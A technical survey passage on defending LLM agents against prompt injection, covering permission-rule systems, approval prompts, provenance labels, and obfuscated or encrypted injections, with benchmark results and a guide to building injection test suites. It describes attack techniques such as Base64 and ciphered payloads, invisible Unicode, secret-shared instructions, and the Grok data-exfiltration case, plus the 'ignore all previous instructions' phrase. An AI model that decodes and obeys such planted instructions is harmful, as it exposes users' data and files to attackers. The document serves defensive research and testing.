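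Tools can also label themselves. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* describes two labels that Chrome recommends, one marking a tool's output as untrusted and another marking the tool as read-only. These help when the tool's developer is honest, but a malicious site can label a purchasing tool read-only. The MCP specification requires agents to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path*. A sensible rule is to accept labels that warn of risk from any tool, but to accept labels that claim safety, such as read-only, only from trusted tools.

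TechRepublic also reports Microsoft's advice to approve specific publishers and tools, record each tool's description and permissions at deployment, and review any later change before sensitive use. This suits a company with a fixed set of tools better than a browser agent, which may first encounter a tool mid-task. Chrome's guidance for browser agents includes limiting which sites the agent can interact with and assuming that a tool can change something unless it is explicitly marked as read-only. That assumption protects the user only if the agent also ignores read-only marks from sites it has no reason to trust.

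## Permission rules and human approval

A developer who can't label every source can still restrict which calls an agent may make and with what arguments. For example, a rule might check that an email's recipient is on an approved list, without checking where the address came from.

### Progent's rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that works this way. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare values, check a list or match a text pattern. For Bob's document, a slightly simplified rule might be:

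```
allow send_email when {
    to == "bob@example.com",
    attachment match "^/Shared with Bob/[^/]+$"
}
```

This rule lets the agent email only Bob, and only with a file from a folder he is allowed to see. An attacker who edits the meeting notes can't redirect the email or attach a confidential file from elsewhere, but could still make the agent pick the wrong file from that folder. Whoever writes the rule also needs to get Bob's address from somewhere safer than the notes, such as the user's contacts.

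Ordinary code checks each call as follows:

1. It collects the rules for the tool and puts the "forbid" rules first.
2. It applies the first rule whose conditions all hold.
3. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

By default, the agent then receives an error message that explains the refusal and repeats the user's task, so it can try something else. A developer can instead have Progent stop the agent or ask the user.

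Progent also has a proxy mode, which leaves the agent's code unchanged. The user routes the agent's connections to its model and MCP servers through the proxy, which checks the calls. The proxy can't control tools built into the agent, because they don't use those connections. To cover them, a developer has to add a few lines of code to the agent.

Shi and colleagues reported in 2025 that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten agent scenarios and five templates for planted instructions, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many user tasks with Progent as without it. Both tests used static attack sets and GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

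Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. The researchers also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Progent can't stop these, because booking a hotel is what the user asked for.

### Conseca and FORGE

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system developed at Google that writes a new policy for every task. A language model receives the user's request, the tool documentation and any context the developer trusts, such as the user's list of email addresses. It returns a constraint for each tool with a reason in plain English, and ordinary code enforces the constraints. The model never reads emails or other tool results, so text planted there can't influence the rules. In the case of Bob's document, the model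 could take his address from the list, but it couldn't find out which document he wanted.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype on 20 file and email tasks. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with a fixed policy that blocked all changes. The security test used a single planted email asking the agent to forward messages about urgent vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

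Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, whose rules are in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for database queries. In a Datalog rule, the left side holds if everything on the right does:

```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

This rule blocks any unapproved call `a` to a protected service. Datalog suits a reference monitor because rule evaluation always terminates and gives the same answer for the same facts. In one test, the median check took less than a millisecond.

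Unlike Progent and Conseca, FORGE tracks where information came from. It keeps a graph of the messages and tool results that may have influenced each call, which its rules can refer to. A developer can therefore forbid a coding agent from publishing code until security scans have covered every recent edit.

Palumbo and colleagues used this to compare FIDES's policy with FORGE's own rules on AgentDojo. They tested each with and without an extra measure, in which the software repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. With that measure alone, 14.1% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 83.7% of tasks when nobody was attacking. Adding FIDES's policy cut attack success to 0.6% but also cut task completion to 33.2%. FORGE's rules check whether the user requested the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source, so the agent can still act after reading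 an untrusted email. Adding these rules instead gave 0.9% attack success and 62.5% task completion. Much of the loss in task completion from separation therefore depends on the policy, even when the same software enforces it.

| System | Who writes the rules | What the rules can check | When the rules change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, with optional handwritten rules | The tool and arguments of the current call | During the task; new permissions need approval |
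| Conseca | A model that sees only trusted context | The tool and arguments of the current call | At the start of each task |
| FORGE | A person, or a model translating a written policy | The call and the events that may have influenced it | Not during a task |

### Rules written by people

Handwritten rules can work very well when their author knows the task. On ASB, manual rules based on knowledge of which tools to trust cut Progent's attack success rate to zero. But a general assistant may receive requests that nobody anticipated. In *Contextual Agent Security*, the strict fixed policy made every task impossible, while the permissive one allowed the malicious forwarding. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent's handwritten policies as error-prone, even with the tools that Shi and colleagues provide for checking them.

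Progent lets an organisation, a developer and a user each add permanent rules, in order of priority. A company can therefore forbid payments to new accounts once instead of for every task. But permanent rules can't cover the details of each request, so something still has to write narrower ones.

A rule on arguments also can't restrict where a value comes from. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which hidden text in a PDF names an attacker's GitHub repository. A list of banned domains wouldn't help, because the user's repository is on the same site. The researchers built seven multi-step workflows to test this weakness, and a checker that ignored the source of each field wrongly accepted all seven.

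### Rules written by a model

A model can write a policy for each request in seconds, but its mistakes then become part of the trusted system. In one of Conseca's published examples, the user asks for replies to urgent work emails. The policy's stated reason is that the recipient must be on the work email list, but the constraint only checks that the address contains `@work.com`. It would also accept `eve@work.com.example.net`, which belongs to a different domain. Conseca relies on experts to notice when a reason and its constraint don't match, which most users aren't equipped to do.

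FORGE has a similar weakness when a model translates written instructions into Datalog. The translation is not guaranteed to be correct, and the monitor will enforce any mistakes in it. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement.

The risk is greater when the model revises the rules after reading untrusted content. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarising recent emails and posting the summary to Slack, so the agent needs new permissions, which it can identify only by reading the email. A planted instruction to forward the inbox would reach the agent in the same way.

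Progent handles this with a second check. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. When the model proposes a new policy $P'$, a solver tests whether

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

If the solver finds that the model's update only removes permissions, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval from a person or a preset rule. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed approval. This check makes the model's updates much safer, but an earlier approval can still be too broad. For example, if someone has approved Slack messages to anyone and planted text then gets the model to restrict the recipient to the attacker, the solver accepts the change because it only removes permissions.

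Shi and colleagues obtained the headline results without this protection, having Progent approve every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore depended on the policy model's judgement. Leaving the first policy unchanged gave a rate of 2.5%. Rejecting all expansions gave the lowest rate of the automatic options, and having a person review each expansion reduced it to zero. Shi and colleagues assumed that this reviewer had strong security awareness, so the zero is a best case for human approval.

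Shi and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the policy model, which raised the success rate only slightly.

### Tasks that must act on untrusted content

An agent can't carry out the request "if this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar" without letting the email influence a privileged call. A developer has three main options.

**The user can approve a narrow action in advance**, as in the earlier example of permitting one event on their own calendar with no other participants. A Progent-style rule could enforce everything except the limit of one event, because its conditions apply to one call at a time. It couldn't stop a planted instruction from creating fifty events. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge the same gap in Conseca, noting that sending one email may be harmless but flooding an inbox is not. A FORGE rule could enforce the limit by referring to earlier calls, and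 Zheng and colleagues' permissions can expire after one use.

**The system can ask the user to endorse the action.** Endorsement is a trusted party's deliberate decision to treat an untrusted value or action as trusted. In the scheme that Narisetty and colleagues take from Biba, untrusted data can legitimately gain authority only through endorsement. The user would see the proposed event and accept or reject it. The acceptance must reach the monitor through a channel that neither the model nor the email can write to. Otherwise an attacker could write that the user has already agreed.

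The agent could refuse to change the calendar and only report that the email looks like a meeting request. This is safe but leaves most of the user's task undone.

Advance approval seems best for the calendar, because the worst outcome is a false entry that the user can delete. It doesn't work for Alice's to-do list, where the kind of action the agent takes depends on the email. Conseca's policy model can't read such an email, so it has to predict which actions the task will require. The resulting policy may block the task by allowing too few actions, or permit the forwarding seen in the test by allowing too many. A better approach is for the agent to show the list and let the user request the items they want. The authority for each item then comes from the user, who at least knows what they are asking for.

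Endorsement suits calls that are serious but infrequent, such as paying an invoice to a new account. How much it protects the user depends on whether they can tell a good request from a bad one.

### What an approval prompt must show

If the agent asks "Send Bob the document?", the user has no reason to say no. The prompt repeats their own request, and the attacker's address would produce exactly the same question. An informative prompt would show the resolved arguments, meaning the values the tool will actually receive, and the source of each one:

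> Send "Budget draft" to bob@example.net?
> The address comes from the meeting notes, which someone outside your organisation edited yesterday. Bob's address in your contacts is bob@example.com.

Progent could supply the first line but not the second, because it keeps no record of where values came from. The second line requires provenance labels or something similar. The software should take these facts from its own records instead of the agent's explanation, since forged data can lead the agent to give a convincing reason for a bad call. If any argument changes after the user approves, the approval should lapse.

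Many products tell users little about the action they are asked to approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts in ChatGPT Actions and Manus that ask whether to allow an action without giving any context. Most prompts in production show a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. Of 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, problems with user review contributed to 105. Approval was automatic in 80 of these and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports in both groups.

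Even seeing a tool call's exact arguments may not be enough for a user to decide whether to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so the user can only spot the problem by knowing what went into the file.

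Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and compared four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original limits and a log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
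| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The fourth prompt included a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the evidence. Its advantage over the log is uncertain: the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The overall pattern is clearer and suggests that people make better decisions when they can see more of what matters. But participants with the best prompt still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests in the study were unsafe and each person made only 12 decisions, whereas a real user sees far more prompts, very few of which are attacks.

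### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, says that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. In a more revealing test, which used commands known to be dangerous, human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to the blog Hyrax, which relays Anthropic's figures. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

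Software practitioners quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were under pressure. A system that learns permissions from past approvals may therefore treat approvals given out of tiredness as real consent. Denying a request can also lead to more prompts, because agents look for another way to do the task.

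Some users respond by turning the permission prompts off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid them: a sandbox, which takes work to configure, and a setting that skips all permission checks, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. "Always allow" buttons have a similar but smaller effect, because each click permanently widens what the agent may do without approval.

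Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, which blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The classifier did much better than the human testers, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. However, the figures come from the company that sells the product. The classifier is also a detection defence, so an attacker can look for more commands like the 116 it missed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often offer a model reviewer as the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users may have little or no control over the reviewer.

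Deterministic rules can also reduce the number of approval prompts by allowing routine calls and blocking forbidden ones. The user then decides only the cases where an untrusted value would determine something important. Approving a whole plan at the start also means fewer interruptions, but the plan for Bob's document doesn't include an address yet, so the user would still need to see the address before the email is sent.

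## Obfuscated and encrypted injections

A classifier that screens a web page and a person who reviews an approval prompt must both be able to read the injected text. In an obfuscated injection, the attacker disguises, encodes or encrypts the text, so something has to recover the instruction before the agent can follow it.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, distinguish visibility, which is whether the user's view shows the text, from interpretability, which is whether a reviewer could understand the text once it is exposed. An instruction in an HTML comment is hidden but easy to read once found. A string in Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, may be in plain view, but most people can't understand it.

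For testing a defence, it is useful to sort disguises by what must happen before the agent can read the instruction:

| Disguise | What must happen first | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden or lookalike characters | Often nothing for the model, but a filter or reviewer must expose or normalise the text | Whether the filter and the reviewer see the same text as the model |
| Simple encodings and ciphers | The model decodes the text by itself | Whether the filter can read everything the model can |
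| Encryption with the key supplied | The agent runs a decryption program | Whether the defence holds when untrusted text comes back as a tool's output |
| Split instructions | The agent combines pieces from several places | Whether the defence connects inputs that look harmless separately |

### Hidden text

Skills are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *When Skills Lie* (2026) describes injections in comments inside these files. A person viewing the formatted page doesn't see the comments, but the model receives the raw text.

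When a few letters in a word are replaced with lookalikes from another alphabet, the word still seems normal to a person, but a filter that searches for the exact word won't find it.

Invisible Unicode characters are harder to place in the table because models don't always read them as text. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) hid instructions in trivia questions, telling the model to give a particular wrong answer. The experiment tested five models with two invisible encodings and collected 8,308 graded answers. Averaged over all the encoded cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the hidden instruction 0.8% of the time without a Python tool and 49.2% with one. For GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 0.1% to 20.6%.

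Even with Python available, compliance stayed between 0% and 11% when nothing told the model that the text contained a code. With both Python and decoding hints, it reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding. Graves put the hints in the system prompt, which the author of a web page can't normally edit, so an attacker who could only write hints on the page might get lower compliance.

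The models also differed in which encoding they could read. With the tool and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in one encoding and almost none in the other, while Claude Opus 4 did better with the second. A test that used only one encoding could make a vulnerable model look safe.

Software can remove some of these characters before the model reads the text, but Graves warns against removing every zero-width character because emoji and several Indian scripts use them.

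### Encodings the model can read

Many models can decode Base64 or a simple letter-substitution cipher without running any code. *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (Chen, Chen and Yu, 2026) reports that Greshake and colleagues showed as early as 2023 that Bing Chat could decode and follow a Base64 injection.

Obfuscation can get an injection past the agent's own resistance as well as an external filter. Chang and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked Claude to follow the setup instructions in a PDF. Claude rejected a destructive command in plain text, but a version with two layers of simple encoding succeeded.

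A filter can detect that a text is encoded without decoding it. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, use the fact that tokenisers give common words their own tokens but have to split unfamiliar strings into short fragments. In their example, a 613-character passage from a speech takes 128 tokens in English and 294 after a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Their filter flags text with a low average number of characters per token:

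$$\overline{\mathrm{CPT}} = \frac{\text{number of characters}}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

The researchers applied five encodings to about 20,000 English prompts. The filter distinguished encoded prompts from ordinary ones with at least 99.1% accuracy for every encoding, using a threshold between 2.69 and 2.92, depending on the tokeniser. For pages that mix ordinary and encoded text, they suggest applying the same test to a short window that slides along the text.

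This takes little compute and would catch many crude attacks, but it doesn't reveal what the encoded text means. Those tests used prompts, whereas a web page or code repository may contain harmless embedded images, file hashes and long identifiers, so an agent that refused every page containing such strings would be of little use.

### Encryption with the key supplied

A model can't decode a modern cipher such as AES just by generating text, even if it has the key, so the agent has to run a decryption program. In a ciphertext-plus-key case, the attacker supplies the ciphertext together with the means of decrypting it. The attacker encrypts the instruction only to keep it unreadable until after the filter has checked the page.

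In principle, a filter could decrypt the text too. It would have to find the key, work out the method, run the program and check the result for another encrypted layer. It would also need as much computing time as the agent. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) examines the limits of filtering under cryptographic assumptions and discusses time-lock puzzles, which can't be solved without a preset amount of computation. If an attacker hid an instruction behind such a puzzle, a filter with less computing time than the agent would have to stop before it reached the answer.

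### The Grok disclosure

*Zero-click Grok data theft*, published by the security company Adversa AI in August 2026, describes a demonstration of this kind of attack on the web version of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The user asked Grok to summarise a web page that contained encrypted text and the means of decrypting it. Grok decrypted the text with its own code tool and followed the instructions inside. It then opened a web address belonging to the attacker, which disclosed the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation because the address included them. Adversa AI saw no warning and no request for confirmation.

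Adversa AI reported the problem to xAI on 3 June 2026, both directly and through xAI's bug bounty programme. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no timetable for a fix, and it did not respond to follow-ups on 4 and 10 August. Adversa AI could still reproduce the attack on 19 August and published its account the next day, withholding the working payload.

Adversa AI, which reported this finding, sells a product that it says blocks such attacks. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) repeats the company's account but describes no independent test.

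Adversa AI attributes the result to models treating the output of code they have just run as more trustworthy than a fetched page. This is plausible, but the disclosure gives no success rate and does not compare the attack with the same instructions in plain text or a simpler encoding. The demonstration therefore shows that Grok could be attacked this way, but not how much the encryption contributed. Adversa AI says that testing is needed to determine whether a weaker encoding would get past a particular system's filters.

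The final step was a privileged tool call, even though it looked like ordinary browsing. The user had asked for a summary of one page, which did not require sending their conversation to another address. A monitor could have blocked the call for that reason without detecting the encryption.

### Instructions in pieces

An attacker can also split an instruction so that no single piece looks dangerous. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Devin, a coding agent, that used two web pages. The first page made the agent start a local web server for its files and visit the second page. The second page made the agent open the server to the internet and reveal the address.

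The pieces of an attack can also be spread through one document. Some screening classifiers read only about 512 tokens at a time, while the agent's model can read far more. *GuardNet* (2026) describes an example involving Llama Prompt Guard 2. When Zhou and colleagues interleaved fragments of attacks with other text, the classifier missed every attack because no window contained enough of the instruction to look suspicious.

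A longer window would help against that attack, but not against one whose pieces are in separate sources. Chen and colleagues cite ShareLock, which uses Shamir's secret sharing to spread a malicious instruction across several tool descriptions. This method splits a secret into pieces so that a chosen number of them can reconstruct it, while any smaller number reveals nothing about it. A scanner that examined each description separately could not recover the instruction, however much computing time it had.

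### Recovering an instruction and acting on it

An encrypted injection can fail because the agent never decrypts it, or because the agent decrypts it and declines to act. A better code tool may remove the first obstacle, but the second depends on how the model responds to text it can read.

In their October 2026 study, Chen and colleagues measured the two stages separately. They took 139 pairs of injections and user tasks from Skill-Inject, a benchmark of malicious skill files, and tested eight models on two variants:

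- In the simple variant, the injected instruction was in a Caesar cipher, and a separate skill explained how to decode it.
- In the layered variant, the instruction was in a modern cipher. A second message, itself in a Caesar cipher, told the agent how to decrypt it, and another skill supplied the decryption program.

A judge model, GPT-6 Luna, used the agent's logs to decide whether it had recovered the complete instruction, tried to carry it out and achieved the attacker's goal. The overall attack success rate can then be split into two parts:

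$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{recovery}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{recovery})$$

This works because Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent had first recovered the whole instruction. For GPT-6 Sol in the layered variant, the calculation is

$$\frac{131}{139} \times \frac{41}{131} = \frac{41}{139}$$

GPT-6 Sol recovered the instruction in 94.2% of cases, and the attack succeeded in 31.3% of those, or 29.5% of all cases. The model attempted the attacker's action in 39.6% of all cases, including some where it didn't achieve the attacker's goal.

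The results for all eight models were as follows. "After recovery" is the share of recovered instructions that led to a successful attack.

| Model | Simple: recovered | Simple: after recovery | Simple: overall | Layered: recovered | Layered: after recovery | Layered: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 53.2% | 59.5% | 31.7% | 71.2% | 56.6% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 46.8% | 44.6% | 20.9% | 26.6% | 27.0% | 7.2% |
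| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 84.2% | 56.4% | 47.5% | 93.5% | 38.5% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.4% | 7.3% | 5.8% | 38.8% | 11.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.1% | 33.3% | 5.0% | 61.9% | 10.5% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 25.9% | 44.4% | 11.5% | 94.2% | 31.3% | 29.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 55.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 0.0% | n/a | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60.4% | 33.3% | 20.1% | 36.0% | 6.0% | 2.2% |

Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Luna had similar overall attack success rates in the simple variant, 5.8% and 5.0%, but for different reasons. Qwen recovered 78.4% of the instructions and rarely carried them out. Luna recovered only 15.1%, so its low rate is weaker evidence of how it would respond to instructions it could read. The layered variant provides stronger evidence, because Luna recovered 61.9% of the instructions there and the attack still succeeded in only 6.5% of cases.

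A low recovery rate can also mean that the model resisted the attack. In some layered runs, Qwen decoded the outer message, identified it as a prompt injection and stopped before decrypting the rest. Chen and colleagues counted these runs as failures to recover the instruction, even though Qwen had decoded enough to recognise the attack. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the API returned a refusal error in 41 of the 139 simple cases. These errors ended the run, which could also stop the user's own task.

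The extra layer raised the attack success rate for three models and lowered it for the other five. The explanatory skill was not always necessary. When Chen and colleagues removed it from the simple variant and told the agent only that a line was ciphertext, the success rate barely changed for Muse-Glimmer-30B, at 46.0%, but fell from 31.7% to 13.7% for Gemma-4-31B.

Two skill scanners rarely flagged the files. Cisco's scanner rated 6 of the 139 files in the simple variant and 4 in the layered variant as unsafe, while SkillRisk flagged none. Cisco's warnings may have been about something else in the files.

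The peak success rates of 47.5% and 40.3% probably overstate the danger of this attack in ordinary skills. Chen and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol to shorten the skill files, which may have made the ciphertext more prominent. With the original, longer files, the layered variant's success rate fell from 40.3% to 1.4% against Gemma-4-31B and from 36.0% to 8.6% against Muse-Glimmer-30B. The shortening also changed the files' wording and structure, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. Chen and colleagues didn't test the same instructions in plain text, which would have shown how much the disguise helped.

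### Labels on decrypted text

The condition for "cannot authorise" covers all untrusted content, including an encrypted page, so a separation defence doesn't have to read the instruction. If the defence meets this condition, the instruction can't authorise a privileged tool call, whether the agent recovers the instruction in 94% of cases or in none.

For a defence that uses provenance labels, decrypted text must inherit the label of the ciphertext. Let $c$ be the ciphertext, $k$ the key and $m = D(k, c)$ the decrypted text. Under the usual rule for combining labels,

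$$\ell(m) = \ell(c) \sqcup \ell(k)$$

In the Grok case, the ciphertext and the key both came from the attacker's page, so the decrypted text would be untrusted. It would still be untrusted if the user had supplied the key, because the ciphertext determines its content. Similarly, an instruction assembled from pieces is untrusted if any piece is untrusted.

The label must also stay attached when the model copies the ciphertext into a program. It does if everything the model writes takes the combined label of its context, as in Costa and colleagues' basic planner. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says this kind of cautious assumption is currently the only one available for text a model produces. A tracker that recognises values by their appearance, as PACE does, could lose track of the text after decryption because the plaintext looks nothing like the ciphertext.

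Labels also have to persist if the agent stores the ciphertext one day and receives the key on another. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that saves each result with its label and restores both when a later request uses the result. The planner sees only a description of the saved result. In tests on ordinary injections, label checks cut attack success to zero on AgentDojo and to 0.2% on a version with several linked requests. But task completion without an attack fell from 53.0% to 29.0% on AgentDojo, mainly because many legitimate tasks need to act on outside data. The tests did not include encrypted injections, so they support the general method more than its use against them.

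Some designs can resist disguised text without labels. If a plan-then-execute agent is asked to summarise a page, its plan would have no step for running code or opening a second address. In the dual-LLM pattern, the quarantined model might decode Base64, but it has no code tool to decrypt a modern cipher. In either design, any text the model decodes could still make the summary false.

People sometimes need an agent to trust decrypted text, for example when a colleague sends encrypted instructions, but successful decryption isn't enough to justify that trust. Two of the three ciphers in Chen and colleagues' study have a built-in check that nobody has altered the message, and added code gives the third a similar check. These checks can't show that the author is trustworthy when the attacker chose the key. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that authenticated provenance, such as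 signed documentation, might justify a more permissive label, though the decision would then depend on who signed it.

### A code tool with a trusted label

The argument fails if the code tool's output automatically counts as trusted. When the tool decrypts an attacker's message, the output is still text the attacker wrote. A developer might trust it anyway because the tool is part of their own system and performs calculations correctly.

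The error is possible in Microsoft's Agent Framework because, according to Microsoft, a label the developer declares for a whole tool overrides the labels of its inputs. Microsoft intends these labels for tools that bring in new data, but a code tool often transforms data the agent already has.

Suppose a user asks an agent to open an encrypted attachment using the password in the same email, and the email is from an attacker. In a system that hides untrusted data from the planner and lets tools work on it through variables, the following could happen:

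1. The software labels the attachment and the password untrusted and gives the planner only their variable names.
2. The planner passes both variables to the code tool, which decrypts the attachment.
3. The tool's declared label replaces the labels of its inputs, so the decrypted text counts as trusted.
4. The planner reads the text, including an instruction to overwrite a file, and requests that call.
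5. The policy finds no untrusted content in the planner's context and allows the call.

With inherited labels, the text at step 3 would stay untrusted. The software would either hide it from the planner or, if the planner read it, mark the planner's context as untrusted and block the call.

The wrong label does less damage if the planner has already read the original email as plain text. The planner's context is then untrusted, and adding a result labelled trusted can't change that. Hiding the email from the planner is normally safer, but it removes this protection. A separate confidentiality rule could still stop the agent from posting private files in public, but not from overwriting them.

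The code tool also needs a restricted sandbox. If the sandbox has network access or holds credentials, a program could disclose data while it runs, before any label on its output takes effect. A developer can make it safer for the tool to process untrusted data by removing both.

Decrypted text also inherits any wrong label on its source. Chang and colleagues describe an attack that added invisible instructions to a legitimate skill, which they class as a trusted source because the user had accepted it. If a system labels all installed skills as trusted, an encrypted instruction in one of them will keep that label after decryption. Limiting what a skill may decide, as IntentCap does, would help.

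## Building and scoring an obfuscated test suite

A developer who has chosen a defence must still test whether it works on disguised text in their own system. Published success rates can't show this, because Chen and colleagues' results varied widely between models and also changed with the length of the skill files. The developer needs test cases that differ in known ways and a score that records how far each attack got.

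### A grid of test cases

Each test case combines one choice from each row:

| Dimension | What it sets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker goal | The privileged call that the injection asks for | Send an email, change a file, make a payment |
| Place of delivery | Where the agent meets the text | An email, a web page, a skill file, saved memory |
| Disguise | What must happen before the agent can read the instruction | None, invisible characters, Base64, a modern cipher, split text |
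| User task | What the user asked the agent to do | Summarise an email thread, answer a question about a document |

The grid lets the tester change one choice and keep the other three. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) recommends this kind of variation, which changes an attack's wording and form but keeps the attacker's intent fixed.

In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) wrote one instruction telling an agent to send out a company secret, then used a toolkit called PyRIT to produce variants of it. Some variants were longer or in Hindi, while others used Base64, emoji or invisible characters. The attack success rate ranged from 0% for several models to 72.4% for Grok 4. They ran each variant only once, so some of the failures may have been due to chance.

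A full grid of four goals, four places, five disguises and six user tasks already has 480 cases before any repeats. The tester can run a sample, as long as every disguise appears with every goal and in every place.

The user task must require the agent to read the injected text. In one task from WASP, a benchmark for web agents, the user asks the agent to comment "we are working on it" on an issue. The agent can do this without reading the issue's description, which contains the injection. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaced this task with one in which the right comment depends on whether the description mentions critical data loss.

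### Harmless marker actions

The injected instruction should ask for a harmless action that leaves a clear trace and needs the same permission as a real attack, such as emailing a random code to a test account. Graves hid instructions to give a wrong trivia answer, which is safe and easy to grade. But answering a question isn't a privileged tool call, so the experiment couldn't show whether a monitor would have blocked one.

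The wording of the instructions also affects compliance. When Graves added an order to ignore all previous instructions, Claude Opus 4's compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 43.7% to 59.6%. A suite with only polite, harmless-sounding instructions could therefore overstate or understate a model's compliance.

Some cases should ask for an action that would be harmful outside the simulation. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues designed 41 such scenarios for a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The harmful action is always close to the agent's real work. In one scenario, an assistant is checking for urgent emails, and the harmful action is to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

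The test environment should contain only dummy data and test accounts, with no real credentials. It should have no route to the internet, including indirect routes like the package service that OpenAI's agents used in the Hugging Face incident. A local server can stand in for the attacker's website. Rall and colleagues gave each variant its own address on their test server, so the log showed which variant had caused each request.

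### Plaintext twins and other controls

Every disguised case needs a twin that gives the same instruction in plain text, with the same goal, place and user task. Comparing the two shows what the disguise contributed:

| Plain version | Disguised version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | The disguise got past a filter or the model's own resistance |
| Succeeds | Fails | The agent didn't recover the instruction, or the disguise made it suspicious |
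| Succeeds | Succeeds | The attack doesn't need the disguise |
| Fails | Fails | Unclear without knowing how far each attack got |

With random outputs, a single pair proves little, so the tester should compare many pairs.

The twins can also show when a defence works only on readable text. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested a defence that alters a model's internal activations. On Qwen-2.5-7B, a small older model, the defence worked against direct and paraphrased injections but weakened when the injections were in Base64 or had letters replaced by similar-looking numbers.

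An encoded attack usually also differs from its plain-text twin by including a note that tells the agent to decode something. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied two safety classifiers and put plain text inside the same note to tell whether a classifier was reacting to the content or to the request to decode. This check removed the largest result that had survived their earlier checks. An agent suite can include the same control by keeping the note and the key but leaving the instruction readable.

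**Can the agent decode it?** In another control, the user asks the agent to decode a harmless sentence, using the same cipher, key and tools as the attack. If the agent can't do this, then not following the encrypted instruction is no evidence of resistance. Graves similarly distinguishes runs with decoding hints, which measure what a model can do, from runs without them, which measure what it does spontaneously.

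Without this control, Zhang and colleagues' first analysis suggested that one classifier understood a cipher but blocked none of the harmful prompts written in it. The model it was built on could not decode that cipher at all, so the researchers discarded the result. They now report such conditions as "unmeasured", because their method can't show whether the classifier decoded the text.

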